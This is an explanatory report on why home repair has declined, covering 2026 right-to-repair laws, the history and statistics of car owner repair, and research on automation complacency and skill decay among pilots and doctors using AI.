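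Manuals and parts are missing partly because prices are low. One Hackaday reader argued that a company that earns very little on each set has no reason to publish documentation for it. But the lack of manuals and parts also reduces repair, even among owners who would gladly do the work. Right-to-repair laws try to remove this obstacle, so they offer a partial test of how much it matters.

### Right-to-repair law in late 2026

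Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to supply owners and independent shops with parts, tools and repair information. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair*, a law firm's survey, counted 13 US states with some such law by July 2026. Nine cover consumer electronics: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Texas and Washington. Fair Share's *More than one-quarter of Americans covered by Right to Repair in 2026* projected that laws in force would cover at least 35.5% of Americans by that autumn.

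State right-to-repair laws vary in what they require. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026) notes that Colorado and Oregon explicitly prohibit parts pairing, but Texas does not. The Texas law took effect on 1 September and covers devices with a wholesale price of at least $50. According to the Tech Care Association's guide for repair shops, *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), manufacturers have up to a year after a device first goes on sale in Texas to provide parts. They may also require remote authorisation before a part will work. Connecticut's law took effect on 1 July, and Kansas's applies only to equipment made for sale from July 2027. In Texas, Connecticut and Kansas, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

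Enforcement of state right-to-repair laws has barely begun. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) found no enforcement in late August. A week later, Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported a case over a refusal to provide parts and manuals.

The European Union puts more of the work on manufacturers, who must repair certain products on request under a directive that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026. *EU repair rules bring spare parts and service capacity into product planning* (Salvador, 2026) gives washing machines, vacuum cleaners, phones and tablets as examples. According to Gizchina's *The EU's Right to Repair Rules Are Now Law* (2026), the duty continues after the guarantee ends, and customers who choose repair get 12 months of extra guarantee. If the directive works,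 Europeans will keep their machines longer, but their repair skills won't necessarily improve, because manufacturers will do the repairs.

Since June 2025, a separate set of EU rules on the design of phones and tablets has required manufacturers to publish repair information. Opsomer (2026) reports in *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules* that 80% of smartphones still lack it. Opsomer works for iFixit, which has an interest in the matter because it campaigns for these laws and sells parts and tools.

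iFixit also found the clearest sign that the laws change what manufacturers do. After Oregon and Colorado restricted parts pairing, its technicians took apart an iPhone 16 Pro and found that Apple no longer disabled automatic brightness and True Tone, a colour adjustment, when owners replaced the screen themselves. Apple may have had other reasons for the change.

There is still no evidence that more people now repair their own devices. Price also remains a problem. Euronews' *Right to repair* (2026) reported in September that for many EU consumers a repair still cost more than a new device. Many Americans do not know that they have these rights. In a survey described in Consumer Reports' *Do You Have the Right to Repair?*, 71% of people in the five states that already had digital repair laws were unsure whether they had any right to repair, only slightly fewer than the 76% nationwide.

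## What happened to home repair of cars

In 1975 the magazine of the ADAC, West Germany's largest motoring club, remarked that nobody worked on his own television and that "only with cars do even laymen tinker". *Maintaining the Mobility of Motor Cars*, the historian Krebs's study of German car repair from 1918 to 1980, quotes the remark. Owner repair of cars has risen as well as fallen, so cars are a harder test than televisions for the idea that convenience makes people lose skills.

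### Drivers who had to be mechanics

The first car owners mostly left repairs to an employee. August Horch, a pioneer of the German car industry, claimed that a car needed repairing about every 100 kilometres. Even if he exaggerated, driving far without a mechanic was risky, so wealthy owners hired a chauffeur who could also make repairs. About half of Germany's cars still had a chauffeur in 1922. Kevin Borg's *Auto Mechanics* (2007), a history of the American trade from the first cars to the "check engine" light, has a chapter on the trouble American owners had with their chauffeur-mechanics.

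Owner repair spread when people who could not afford a chauffeur began to drive. A popular German handbook called *Ohne Chauffeur* ("Without a Chauffeur") went through 13 editions between 1904 and 1930, and its author expected drivers to know nearly as much about repair as a chauffeur did. Outside the cities there was often nobody else to do the work. Many who offered repairs were blacksmiths or fitters with no training in cars, whom Borg calls "ad hoc mechanics". Krebs found that the manuals and readers' letters of the time seldom mentioned saving money. Motorists repaired their cars because they had to or because they distrusted the local blacksmith, and some enjoyed being seen doing it.

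Kathleen Franz's *Tinkering* (2005) covers American motorists from about 1900 to 1939, and is more about what they added to their cars than about repairs. Some drivers patented and sold their accessories, and women used their mechanical skill to claim more independence. Over the same years, large manufacturers gradually took control of invention.

### Garages, and the return of the owner

By the end of the 1920s Germany had about 20,000 repair shops for 420,000 cars, or one for every 21. The ADAC started patrolling main roads in 1928 to help stranded drivers. Cars also became easier to use. Two-thirds of new German cars had an electric starter in 1922, and more than four-fifths did a year later. Someone with little mechanical skill could now own a car without much fear of getting stranded on a country road.

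Owner repair seemed to decline after the war but then came back, which convenience alone would not predict. Motoring magazines printed very little about it in the 1950s, although owners may have been mending their cars without anyone writing about it. The ADAC's magazine started a do-it-yourself column in 1961. The following year a publisher launched *Jetzt helfe ich mir selbst* ("Now I Help Myself"), a series of manuals that each covered one car model. The series sold more than 2.5 million copies by 1975. In the 1970s many larger cities had garages that rented out lifts and tools by the hour, some with as many as 70 bays. In a 1971 study by the oil company Esso, three in ten motorists said they repaired many things themselves, and 37% of car owners called car maintenance a pleasant way to spend their free time.

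Krebs gives several reasons for the revival, and most of them fit the rule that people do a task themselves when it takes less time, effort, parts and risk overall than the alternative. The main reason is a change in who owned cars. West Germany had 518,000 passenger cars in 1950 and 3.5 million in 1959, and in 1956 workers and employees bought 44% of the second-hand cars but only 30% of the new ones. The Esso study showed that wealthier motorists were less inclined to do repairs. Repairs were not becoming more expensive for the average earner. By the ADAC's calculations, repairs for 10,000 kilometres of driving in a small Volkswagen cost about 6% of an average year's pay in 1953 and about 3% in 1973. But the newer owners had less money than the older ones, and so more reason to do their own repairs.

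Professional repair had also become less convenient. In 1966 West Germany had 18,400 workshops for twelve million vehicles, about 650 each, and customers waited longer for an appointment. They could not be sure of the result either. In 1970 the ADAC and the magazine *Stern* sent six cars with ten deliberate faults to 120 garages, which on average did only 59% of the work required for a proper service. Five years later, only one of another 120 garages fixed every fault.

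The professional mechanics' association warned in 1972 that a car repaired by a layman "becomes a weapon", and the German technical inspection body lobbied for a ban on home repairs. The ban never came, and a change made by the manufacturers did the most to limit what owners could do themselves.

### Computers under the bonnet

A driver in the 1960s could tune an engine by ear, turning a screw on the carburettor to change the mix of fuel and air. In a modern car, sensors measure things like the air flowing in and the oxygen left in the exhaust, and a computer uses the readings to set the fuel and spark many times a second. When a reading falls outside its expected range, the computer stores a fault code and turns on a warning light.

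Volkswagen tried to automate fault diagnosis as early as 1971, with equipment that checked 88 parts and functions, but abandoned it after years of complaints from customers and mechanics. Electronic diagnosis became common once computers were built into cars. From the 1996 model year, US rules required new cars to have a standard port through which anyone with a suitable reader could see the engine's fault codes.

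Changes in car design removed some repair jobs and made others easier. In 1978 the roadside patrols of the ADAC, the German motoring club, attributed a quarter of breakdowns to four parts: cable connectors, throttle cables, fan belts and the breaker contacts that timed the spark. Most new petrol cars have no breaker contacts or throttle cable, so their owners can't learn to adjust them. But the owner of a car with a diagnostic port can start from a fault code, which earlier drivers never had. CAT Magazine's *DIY in decline as 76% of motorists struggle with basic maintenance* quotes Martyn Knowles, editor of the British magazine *Car Mechanics*, who says that most of today's home mechanics own a code reader, since one costs less than £100. The code narrows the search, but the owner still has to find the fault. For example, a bad sensor, a split hose or a weak fuel pump can each trigger a code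 for too little fuel in the mixture.

A second barrier on more recent cars is that some repairs need the manufacturer's own software. A mechanic may have to use it to release an electronic parking brake or to pair a new part with the car. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026), in *Closing Shop*, estimate that about one repair in five at independent American garages needs such software, and that buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting takes a median of 1.25 hours each time. Of the mechanics they surveyed, 88% had turned away at least one repair in the past year because they lacked the software. All three work for groups that campaign for repair laws, but the Spokesman-Review's *Mechanics say they're losing business as vehicles get more high tech* (2026) describes the same problem and cites analysts and consumer advocates who see a threat to the survival of small garages. Even trained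 mechanics with a workshop are losing access to some repairs, so it isn't evidence of lost skill when owners don't attempt them.

### What the figures count

In 2005 the Automotive Aftermarket Industry Association, which represented American parts makers, parts shops and garages, found that someone in 70% of US households had done some vehicle maintenance or repair in the past year. Road & Travel Magazine's *Strong Do-it-Yourself Market* presented this as proof that Wall Street was wrong to think the do-it-yourself business was dying. But 88.5% of the consumers surveyed had also paid for professional work that year, so most households must have done both.

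According to Auto Service World's *How DIY came on strong*, Lang Marketing, a research firm that serves the parts trade, estimated that owners who did their own work accounted for 20% of American sales of parts and other car products by volume in 2015, and garages for the rest. By 2021 the owners' share was 23%. Owners accounted for 44% of the growth in between, which implies that their purchases grew by roughly 30% while those of garages grew by about 10%.

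In Britain, a 2025 poll of 2,000 motorists by Warrantywise, which sells warranties against repair bills, found that only 6% attempt their own repairs. CAT Magazine compares this with a 1970 estimate by the National Economic Development Office, a government body, that at least one in three motorists tackled even quite major repairs.

| Figure | What it counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 3, UK, 1970 | Motorists who tackled even quite major repairs | A government economic body |
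| 3 in 10, West Germany, 1971 | Motorists who said they repaired many things themselves | Esso, which sells fuel and oil |
| 70%, US, 2005 | Households where someone did any maintenance or repair in the past year | A trade association for parts and repair businesses |
| 20% in 2015 and 23% in 2021, US | Share of parts and other car products sold | Lang Marketing, a research firm serving the parts trade |
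| 6%, UK, 2025 | Motorists who attempt their own repairs | Warrantywise, which sells repair warranties |

All of these figures could be true at once. In an invented example, a street has ten households. In one year, six of them fit their own wiper blades, at £20 a set, and a seventh fits £180 worth of brake parts. Garages do 21 jobs for the street and fit £1,200 worth of parts. So 70% of the households have done some maintenance, but they did only 25% of the jobs and bought 20% of the parts by value. If a pollster asks who repairs their own car, only the household that did its brakes, or 10%, is likely to say yes. Reading the figures as a fall from 70% to 20% to 6% would therefore be a mistake, because only figures that count the same thing can show a trend.

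The closest comparison is between the one in three British motorists who did "quite major repairs" in 1970 and the 6% who did repairs in 2025. Both figures count people who do repairs, so the fall is probably real. Its size is doubtful because the 2025 figure covers whatever motorists called a repair, and a warranty company has an interest in drivers who feel helpless. Companies that sell parts tend to find the opposite. RAC's *Which generation is most likely to carry out their own car repairs?* reports an eBay survey in which over a quarter of British millennials said they would do repairs themselves to save money, against 18% of baby boomers. The survey measured willingness and did not check whether respondents had ever done a repair.

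*Characteristics of Automotive DIY Consumers*, a summary by the car-trade marketing agency Hedges & Company, cites growth figures for 2017 to 2025 from the Auto Care Association (the 2005 association under a newer name). It reports that the do-it-yourself parts market grew about 65%, or 5.3% a year, and the do-it-for-me market about 53%, or 9.8% a year. The totals and the annual rates cannot both be right. Growth of 65% over eight years is about 6.5% a year, and 53% is about 5.5%. At 9.8% a year, the do-it-for-me market would have more than doubled. The annual rates imply that the do-it-yourself share of the market was shrinking quickly, whereas the totals imply that it grew slightly.

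The same page also gives 5.96% a year for do-it-yourself growth between 2017 and 2024, but *The Growth of Do-it-Yourself Vehicle Repair and Maintenance*, by Haynes, the publisher of the best-known repair manuals, gives the same figure for the years since 2020. The Auto Care Association's own announcement, *New Report* (2026), reports only that the whole market grew 3.9% in 2025 and does not separate owners from garages. If the totals are the reliable part, and owners bought 19% of parts in 2017, they would have bought about 20% in 2025. This matches Hedges & Company's account of a spike in 2020 and 2021 followed by a return to the usual fifth.

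### The price of a repair

Since 2000, American car repair prices have risen faster than the prices of parts, new cars and used cars, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis described by Hong (2026) in *'Right to repair' is coming to cars*. Stacker's *Why rising repair costs aren't boosting auto shop profits* (2026) puts the rise since 2019 at 35–40%.

*Rising repair costs and the throwaway society* (McCollough and Qiu, 2021) uses cars as a test case for a wider pattern. As repair has become more expensive relative to new goods, many more people have chosen not to have old products repaired. One standard explanation is the Baumol effect. Factories keep finding ways to make a car with less labour, but a mechanic needs about as long as ever to free a rusted bolt. Garages still have to pay wages that keep mechanics from leaving for better-paid work, so the price of an hour's repair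 rises compared with the price of goods. The Star Tribune's *Why my shocking fender bill might be a good thing* makes the cheerful point that repair looks expensive because the rest of the economy has become so productive.

The Baumol effect works over decades, so it cannot explain a rise in repair prices of more than a third in six years. The Minneapolis Fed's *Despite easing inflation, vehicle repair costs soar* attributes that rise to shortages of parts and mechanics, among other things. The Congressional Research Service suspects that suppliers in a concentrated market may also be charging more than they could under competition. If so, garages do not seem to benefit, since their profits have not risen with their prices.

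Owners threw televisions away because repair was expensive and replacement was cheap, so both paid and home repair declined. Cars turned out differently because a new one costs many times more than a repair. The average repair bill is about $838, according to figures from the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book cited by Stacker, and few people scrap a working car over that. They keep cars for longer, and the average age of American cars and light trucks has reached a record 12.9 years. An owner who finds the bill too high can put the work off or do it at home. *Auto Maintenance DIY and Deferrals Are Shaping Aftermarket Performance in 2025* (2025), by the market research firm Circana, describes both. Store sales of motor oil to people who change their own had grown for five years in a row. Circana attributed the growth at first to the spare time people had in the pandemic, and later to their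 wish to save money.

In surveys that Lang Marketing describes in AutoInc.'s *Lang Aftermarket iReport*, the share of American do-it-yourselfers who gave saving money as their main reason for repairing their own cars rose from 44% in 2013 to 51% in 2018. Another 20% wanted to be sure the job was done right, 15% enjoyed the work, and 14% found it more convenient than going to a garage. Convenience can therefore also lead people to do the job themselves, especially as garages become fewer and busier.

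### Who may read the car's data

Anyone can plug a reader into a car's diagnostic port, but many new cars also send fault codes and other data wirelessly to the manufacturer, a system called telematics. The driver may then get a warning with a button for booking the nearest dealer. Owners and independent garages often cannot see the data behind the warning.

Massachusetts's 2012 law on access to repair data left out telematics. Voters extended it to wireless data in 2020, and Maine's voters passed a similar law in 2023 with 84% in favour, according to heise's *US ruling*. Morgan Lewis explain that the two laws require manufacturers to give owners and independent garages access to telematics and diagnostic data. Subaru and Kia responded by switching off telematics in cars sold in Massachusetts. The carmakers' lobby, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued to overturn the Massachusetts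 law and lost in February 2025. It told WBUR (2025) that the ruling would create security risks for drivers.

The carmakers appealed. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) reports that at least one judge was "troubled" by parts of the law at the February 2026 hearing. The court urged the two sides to negotiate a technical solution, but the state's attorney general rejected the suggestion of a compromise. In late August, Nelson Mullins' *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* reported that the court had not yet ruled and that the carmakers were still pursuing a separate challenge to Maine's law.

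No federal law guarantees every American owner and garage the diagnostic information and tools that dealers have. The proposed REPAIR Act would do so, but in May 2026 a House committee replaced it with a narrower text, which CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Codifies Industry MOUs* (2026) describes. The new text would turn the industry's voluntary agreements of 2014 and 2015 into law and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them, but it drops the right to telematics data. The committee approved the wider bill containing this text by 48 votes to 1. According to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*, the bill was to move forward as part of a large transport package, the BUILD America 250 Act. The full House never debated that package and is unlikely to before the new Congress meets in January, as Davis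 (2026) points out in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*.

President Trump signed a memorandum on car repair in June 2026, but Carscoops' *The White House Wants To Make It Easier To Fix Your Own Car* (2026) describes the memorandum as fairly narrow. In it, he asks the Environmental Protection Agency to clarify what owners may do to their emissions systems and to approve replacement parts faster, but he does not address diagnostic software or data.

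Most of this fight is between carmakers and independent garages. Changing the oil doesn't require telematics data, so a win for the garages would help home mechanics mainly with harder jobs. Owners who need the data badly enough may also get it for themselves. Hong reports that customers of the electric carmaker Fisker formed an association as the company headed for bankruptcy in 2024. Soon after the bankruptcy filing, the association brought in independent experts to reverse-engineer the cars' software. It also wrote maintenance guides for owners, who learned, like drivers in the 1920s, because nobody else was going to do the work.

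### Weighing the causes

Owners gave up much of their own repair work because cars became more complicated. In the 2005 survey, 38% of do-it-yourselfers said they did less than five years earlier, and their reasons included more complicated repairs, newer cars, age and lack of time. Cars also became more reliable, which gave owners less practice at mending them, and this began before electronics were common. When the ADAC surveyed its members in 1970, owners of a Fiat 125 had to visit a workshop 2.8 times between services. In 1977 the figure for a Toyota Corolla was 0.5.

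Neither cause can explain why people struggle with the easy jobs. In surveys that CAT Magazine cites, 76% of British drivers had difficulty with basic tasks such as topping up fluids, and 57% of the youngest adults said they did not know how to pump up a tyre, which is no harder than it was in 1970. This is the best evidence from cars for learned deference, or for non-acquisition among people whose parents already left everything to the garage. The evidence is limited, though, because nobody seems to have asked drivers the same questions in 1970. Only 6% of the youngest group felt confident about attempting a repair, compared with almost 40% of people over 55, but older drivers have had decades longer to learn, and a single survey cannot show whether they were any more capable at twenty.

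A 2005 Act restricts car repairs in the street, but it is aimed at people who do them for money, and it exempts private owners as long as they do not give the neighbours reasonable cause for annoyance. The magazine also blames this law, but overstates it by saying that it made working on a car in the street illegal unless the car has broken down. A lack of space probably deters more people than the law does, because many have no driveway, and garages that rent out bays struggle to cover their own rent.

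Free instruction helps owners who want to repair their own cars. The American repair YouTuber ChrisFix has more than 11 million subscribers. In a 2024 survey of 1,081 vehicle owners, which the Auto Care Association paid for, people who did their own maintenance were 81% more likely than other owners to turn to YouTube for advice, and 87% of them thought it at least somewhat reliable. Home mechanics do use videos, then, but many would presumably have done the work anyway with a printed manual. Videos also do not make people want to learn. CAT Magazine reports a claim that 90% of British drivers look for advice on social media, yet almost two-thirds of drivers in the survey about basic tasks had no interest in learning more.

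Older cars also suit home mechanics. In the 2024 survey, the typical do-it-yourselfer drove a 2013 model and the typical garage customer a 2016 one. The record age of American cars gives owners more to repair, and many of those cars predate the software locks on newer models. But the Auto Care Association's *U.S. Light Vehicle Automotive Aftermarket Expected to Grow 5.2% in 2026* (2026) forecasts that complex driver-assistance systems will spread through the same fleet, and today's new cars will be old by the late 2030s.

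Car owners now do a narrower range of repairs themselves. American owners still buy about a fifth of all parts, and the jobs they do most are simple ones, such as changing oil and wiper blades or rotating tyres. High prices and spare time can lead owners to do more, as they did in West Germany in the 1960s and in America during the pandemic, and cheap manuals and free videos make this easier. Although repair prices have risen by more than a third, the owners' share of parts has stayed about the same. Higher prices seem to keep people doing the jobs they can already manage, but they seem much less able to bring back work that now needs a manufacturer's password.

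## How reliance becomes a habit and unused skill fades

Price and complexity explain most of the decline in home repair, but they don't explain why many young drivers cannot pump up a tyre. Habit may be part of the reason. Psychologists have studied for decades, mainly in aviation, how people come to rely on a device and how fast an unused skill fades. Hospitals have recently begun to study the same questions about AI.

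### How people learn to stop checking

Reliance usually starts with trust, which Lee and See's 2004 review defines as a person's attitude that a system will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, so a person can have trust or reliance without the other. A driver may distrust her satnav and follow it anyway because she is late. After three years of following it without trouble, she probably no longer asks herself whether she trusts it, and her reliance has become learned deference.

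Someone who defers in this way can miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and it is the typical result of automation complacency. People can also act on a wrong suggestion, as when a driver turns into a closed road because the satnav route runs through it. This is an error of commission, and it comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence.

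Parasuraman ran the classic experiment on complacency with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993. Volunteers flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults. They were supposed to catch the faults the system missed. For some volunteers, the system caught the same proportion of faults throughout. For others, the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with the consistent system were catching substantially fewer of the missed faults than the others were.

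In another experiment, volunteers only had to watch for faults. They caught the ones the automated system missed very efficiently, whether or not the system was consistent. So complacency isn't simply laziness. People with several jobs to do shift their attention away from the one that seems safest, which is often sensible. People who use automation usually have several jobs to do, since being busy is a common reason for using it.

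An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible person comes to stop checking a tool's results. Suppose each use of the tool either succeeds or fails. After *n* successes and no failures, the person estimates the chance that the next use will fail as 1/(*n* + 2). Checking a result takes 2 units of time and effort, and an uncaught failure does 100 units of harm. Checking is worth it as long as 100/(*n* + 2) is more than 2, which is true until *n* reaches 48.

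| Successes so far, with no failures | Estimated chance that the next use fails | Expected loss from not checking | Is a check costing 2 worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 50 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 18 | 1 in 20 | 5 | Yes |
| 48 | 1 in 50 | 2 | No difference |
| 49 | 1 in 51 | 1.96 | No |

Checking is no longer worthwhile after 49 successes. The estimate comes from the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. It assumes that the person starts out considering every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and that the rate never changes. The example also assumes that every failure is equally bad, that the person cannot tell risky uses from safe ones, and that a check always catches a failure. The last assumption is the weakest for AI tools, because a person can check a wrong answer, think it is right,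 and count it as a success.

Luck also affects whether people keep checking a tool. If a tool fails one time in twenty, people who don't check it lose an average of 5 per use, so they ought to check every time. But about one user in twelve would see it succeed 49 times in a row and stop checking.

Even when stopping is reasonable, it can leave the user unprepared. On the same assumptions, someone who has seen 49 successes has an even chance of at least one failure in the next 50 uses. By then they may have lost some of the skill they need to handle it, as the person in the earlier price example did by handing tasks over.

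Losing skill also changes how long checking is worthwhile. If checking becomes harder and the effort doubles from 2 to 4, it stops being worthwhile after only 24 successes, so people who are losing their skill have a reason to defer even more. But a failure also does more harm if the user can no longer put it right. If that harm triples to 300 while the effort of a check stays at 2, the user ought to keep checking until they have seen 149 successes. People feel the extra effort every time they check, but they discover the extra harm only when something goes wrong.

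A long clean record also makes people respond less to a failure. By the same rule, one failure after 49 successes raises the estimate to nearly 4%, and the user should resume checking until they have seen 49 more successes. One failure after 200 successes raises the estimate only to about 1%, still too low to justify checking.

### What workers report about AI and their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The participants gave 936 real examples of tasks. For each one, they reported whether they had thought critically about it and rated whether six mental activities, such as analysing a problem or evaluating an answer, took more or less effort than they would have without the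 tool.

Workers who had more confidence in the AI tool reported less critical thinking, and those who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. Most felt that the tool reduced the effort of thinking, especially if they trusted it. Workers who were sure of their own skills tended to find the work more effortful, particularly judging and applying the tool's answers. With AI, workers put less effort into finding information and writing a first draft, and more into verifying answers and fitting them to the job. Their reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure, the limits of their job, and not knowing enough about a subject to improve the tool's answer.

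The survey results fit the checking example's prediction that people who trust a tool will check it less. They do not show whether people are wrong to check less. Workers relied on AI most readily for routine or low-stakes tasks, where an uncaught mistake does little harm.

The survey also can't show that anyone has lost a skill. Researchers would have to test people's unaided performance at least twice to detect a decline, but Lee and colleagues asked each worker once, about tasks they had done with the tool. Someone who takes the lift every day will truthfully report climbing fewer stairs, but that doesn't tell us whether their legs have got weaker. The link between confidence and thinking could also run the other way, if people who were never inclined to check things find it easier to trust a tool.

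Lee and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say people find it hard to observe their own thinking, so they asked about actions that are signs of it, such as checking an answer against another source. They also point out that a worker who uses an AI answer unchanged may have judged it carefully first.

Some news coverage left out these cautions. Al-Sibai (2025) reported the survey for Futurism under the headline *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*. The article quotes a passage about workers whose judgement is left "atrophied and unprepared", but that passage summarises Bainbridge's 1983 argument, not a result of the survey. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, say that early AI studies in general have found short-term differences, but not a decline that persists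 after people stop using the tool.

### How fast people lose a skill they do not use

Researchers have measured skill decay by training people, testing them, and testing them again after a period without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 such results from 53 articles. It expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. For example, if newly trained typists average 60 words a minute with a standard deviation of 10, a loss of one standard deviation means the average has fallen to 50.

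The average loss across all periods was 0.95 standard deviations. After more than a year without practice, it was 1.27, which puts the average person below about 90% of those who have just finished training. The paper's abstract gives 1.4 for this group, but that is close to the paper's figure for gaps of three to six months. The text then says that the average person performed at "less than 92%" of their former level. A loss of 1.4 means that they would score below about 92% of newly trained people, not that they have lost 8% or 92% of their skill.

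Tatel (2023) repeated this analysis in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech. Tatel included only studies published by 1998 on skills that involve physical movement, such as assembling equipment. The table compares the original accuracy results with Tatel's.

| Time without practice | Average loss, 1998 analysis | Number of results | Average loss, 2023 repeat | Number of results |
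|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | None | 3 | Counted in the next row | |
| Up to a week | 1.01 | 89 | 0.13 | 91 |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 | 13 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 | 19 | 0.66 | 14 |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 | 33 | 0.71 | 67 |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 | 7 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 | 11 | 1.12 | 6 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 | 2.51 | 7 |

Neither set of losses rises smoothly, partly because the studies behind each row tested different tasks and some rows contain very few results. The most striking difference is in the first week, when the 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues found a large loss and Tatel found almost none. The 1998 analysis included skills that depend mainly on remembering facts and steps, which people probably forget sooner than movements. Both analyses found a loss of at least one standard deviation after six months or more.

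Tatel then analysed 457 sources published up to 2022. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a later version of this work in *Psychological Bulletin*, estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06 for each month without practice. On average, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and in speed after about 13 months.

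In the 1998 analysis, the average loss was also larger for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than for physical tasks (0.75). It was larger on tasks scored for accuracy (1.00) than on those scored for speed (0.32), so someone returning to a neglected skill may work at close to their old pace while making many more mistakes. But 88% of the results came from laboratories, and the task categories overlap, so their effects can be hard to separate.

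People also did much worse if the conditions of the second test differed from those in which they had learned the skill. Their loss was 2.07, against 0.94 when the conditions were the same. The larger figure comes from only four results, but the difference suggests that people who do badly when tested without a familiar tool may have lost the skill or may just be struggling with an unfamiliar way of working.

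### Pilots and the autopilot

In most of these studies people stopped practising altogether. Airline pilots still fly regularly, but automation does much of what they once did by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. This computer tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a route the pilots enter before take-off.

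Their hand-flying held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. But while descending towards the airport, they did not make significantly more errors by hand than with the autopilot. However, they missed their assigned speed more often, in 15% of cases without either aid compared with 8% with the autopilot. A study of 16 people could easily fail to detect a modest loss of skill.

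Pilots' hand-flying was worst when they abandoned a landing and climbed away while following the flight director. They missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32, compared with 2 out of 32 without it. Casner and colleagues concluded that following the flight director's commands by hand probably isn't enough to maintain a pilot's skill at reading the instruments.

Navigation without the computer was much worse. The pilots had all trained to navigate with radio beacons, but none had practised it recently. All but one could still tune in to a beacon, but the pilots struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next, and only one made no mistakes. Seven were at least two nautical miles out in locating the point where they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

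The experimenters also secretly switched off the warnings that tell pilots when an instrument has failed, and then introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always noticed a problem but often failed to identify it. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots did not compare it with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to stalling to set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

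About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew without any of the aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often during the airspeed fault (0.76).

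Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their navigation and diagnostic skills if they follow closely what the automation is doing, and lose them if they let it run without monitoring it. This would explain how complacency leads to skill decay, but the experiment cannot prove it. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, and there was no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in older cockpits. The less attentive pilots might have been worse at navigation from the start.

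### Colonoscopists before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Polish doctors before and after they started using AI. Late in 2021, four clinics introduced a system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, while the doctors got used to the system.

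The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With 795 examinations before and 648 after, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

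Doctors working without AI found fewer adenomas in the second period than in the first, but there are several reasons to doubt that this was skill decay. The main one is that the patients may have been different. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. The busier doctors may also have examined each patient faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they took.

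The results with AI switched on also suggest that the patients had changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Earlier trials found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so with similar patients the rate should have risen well above 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already got worse at working without it. Both explanations fit the results, and the study can't show which is right.

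Chance and the season may also explain part of the fall. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start saw the biggest falls, as would happen if an unusually good period gave way to an ordinary one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, averaging 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after.

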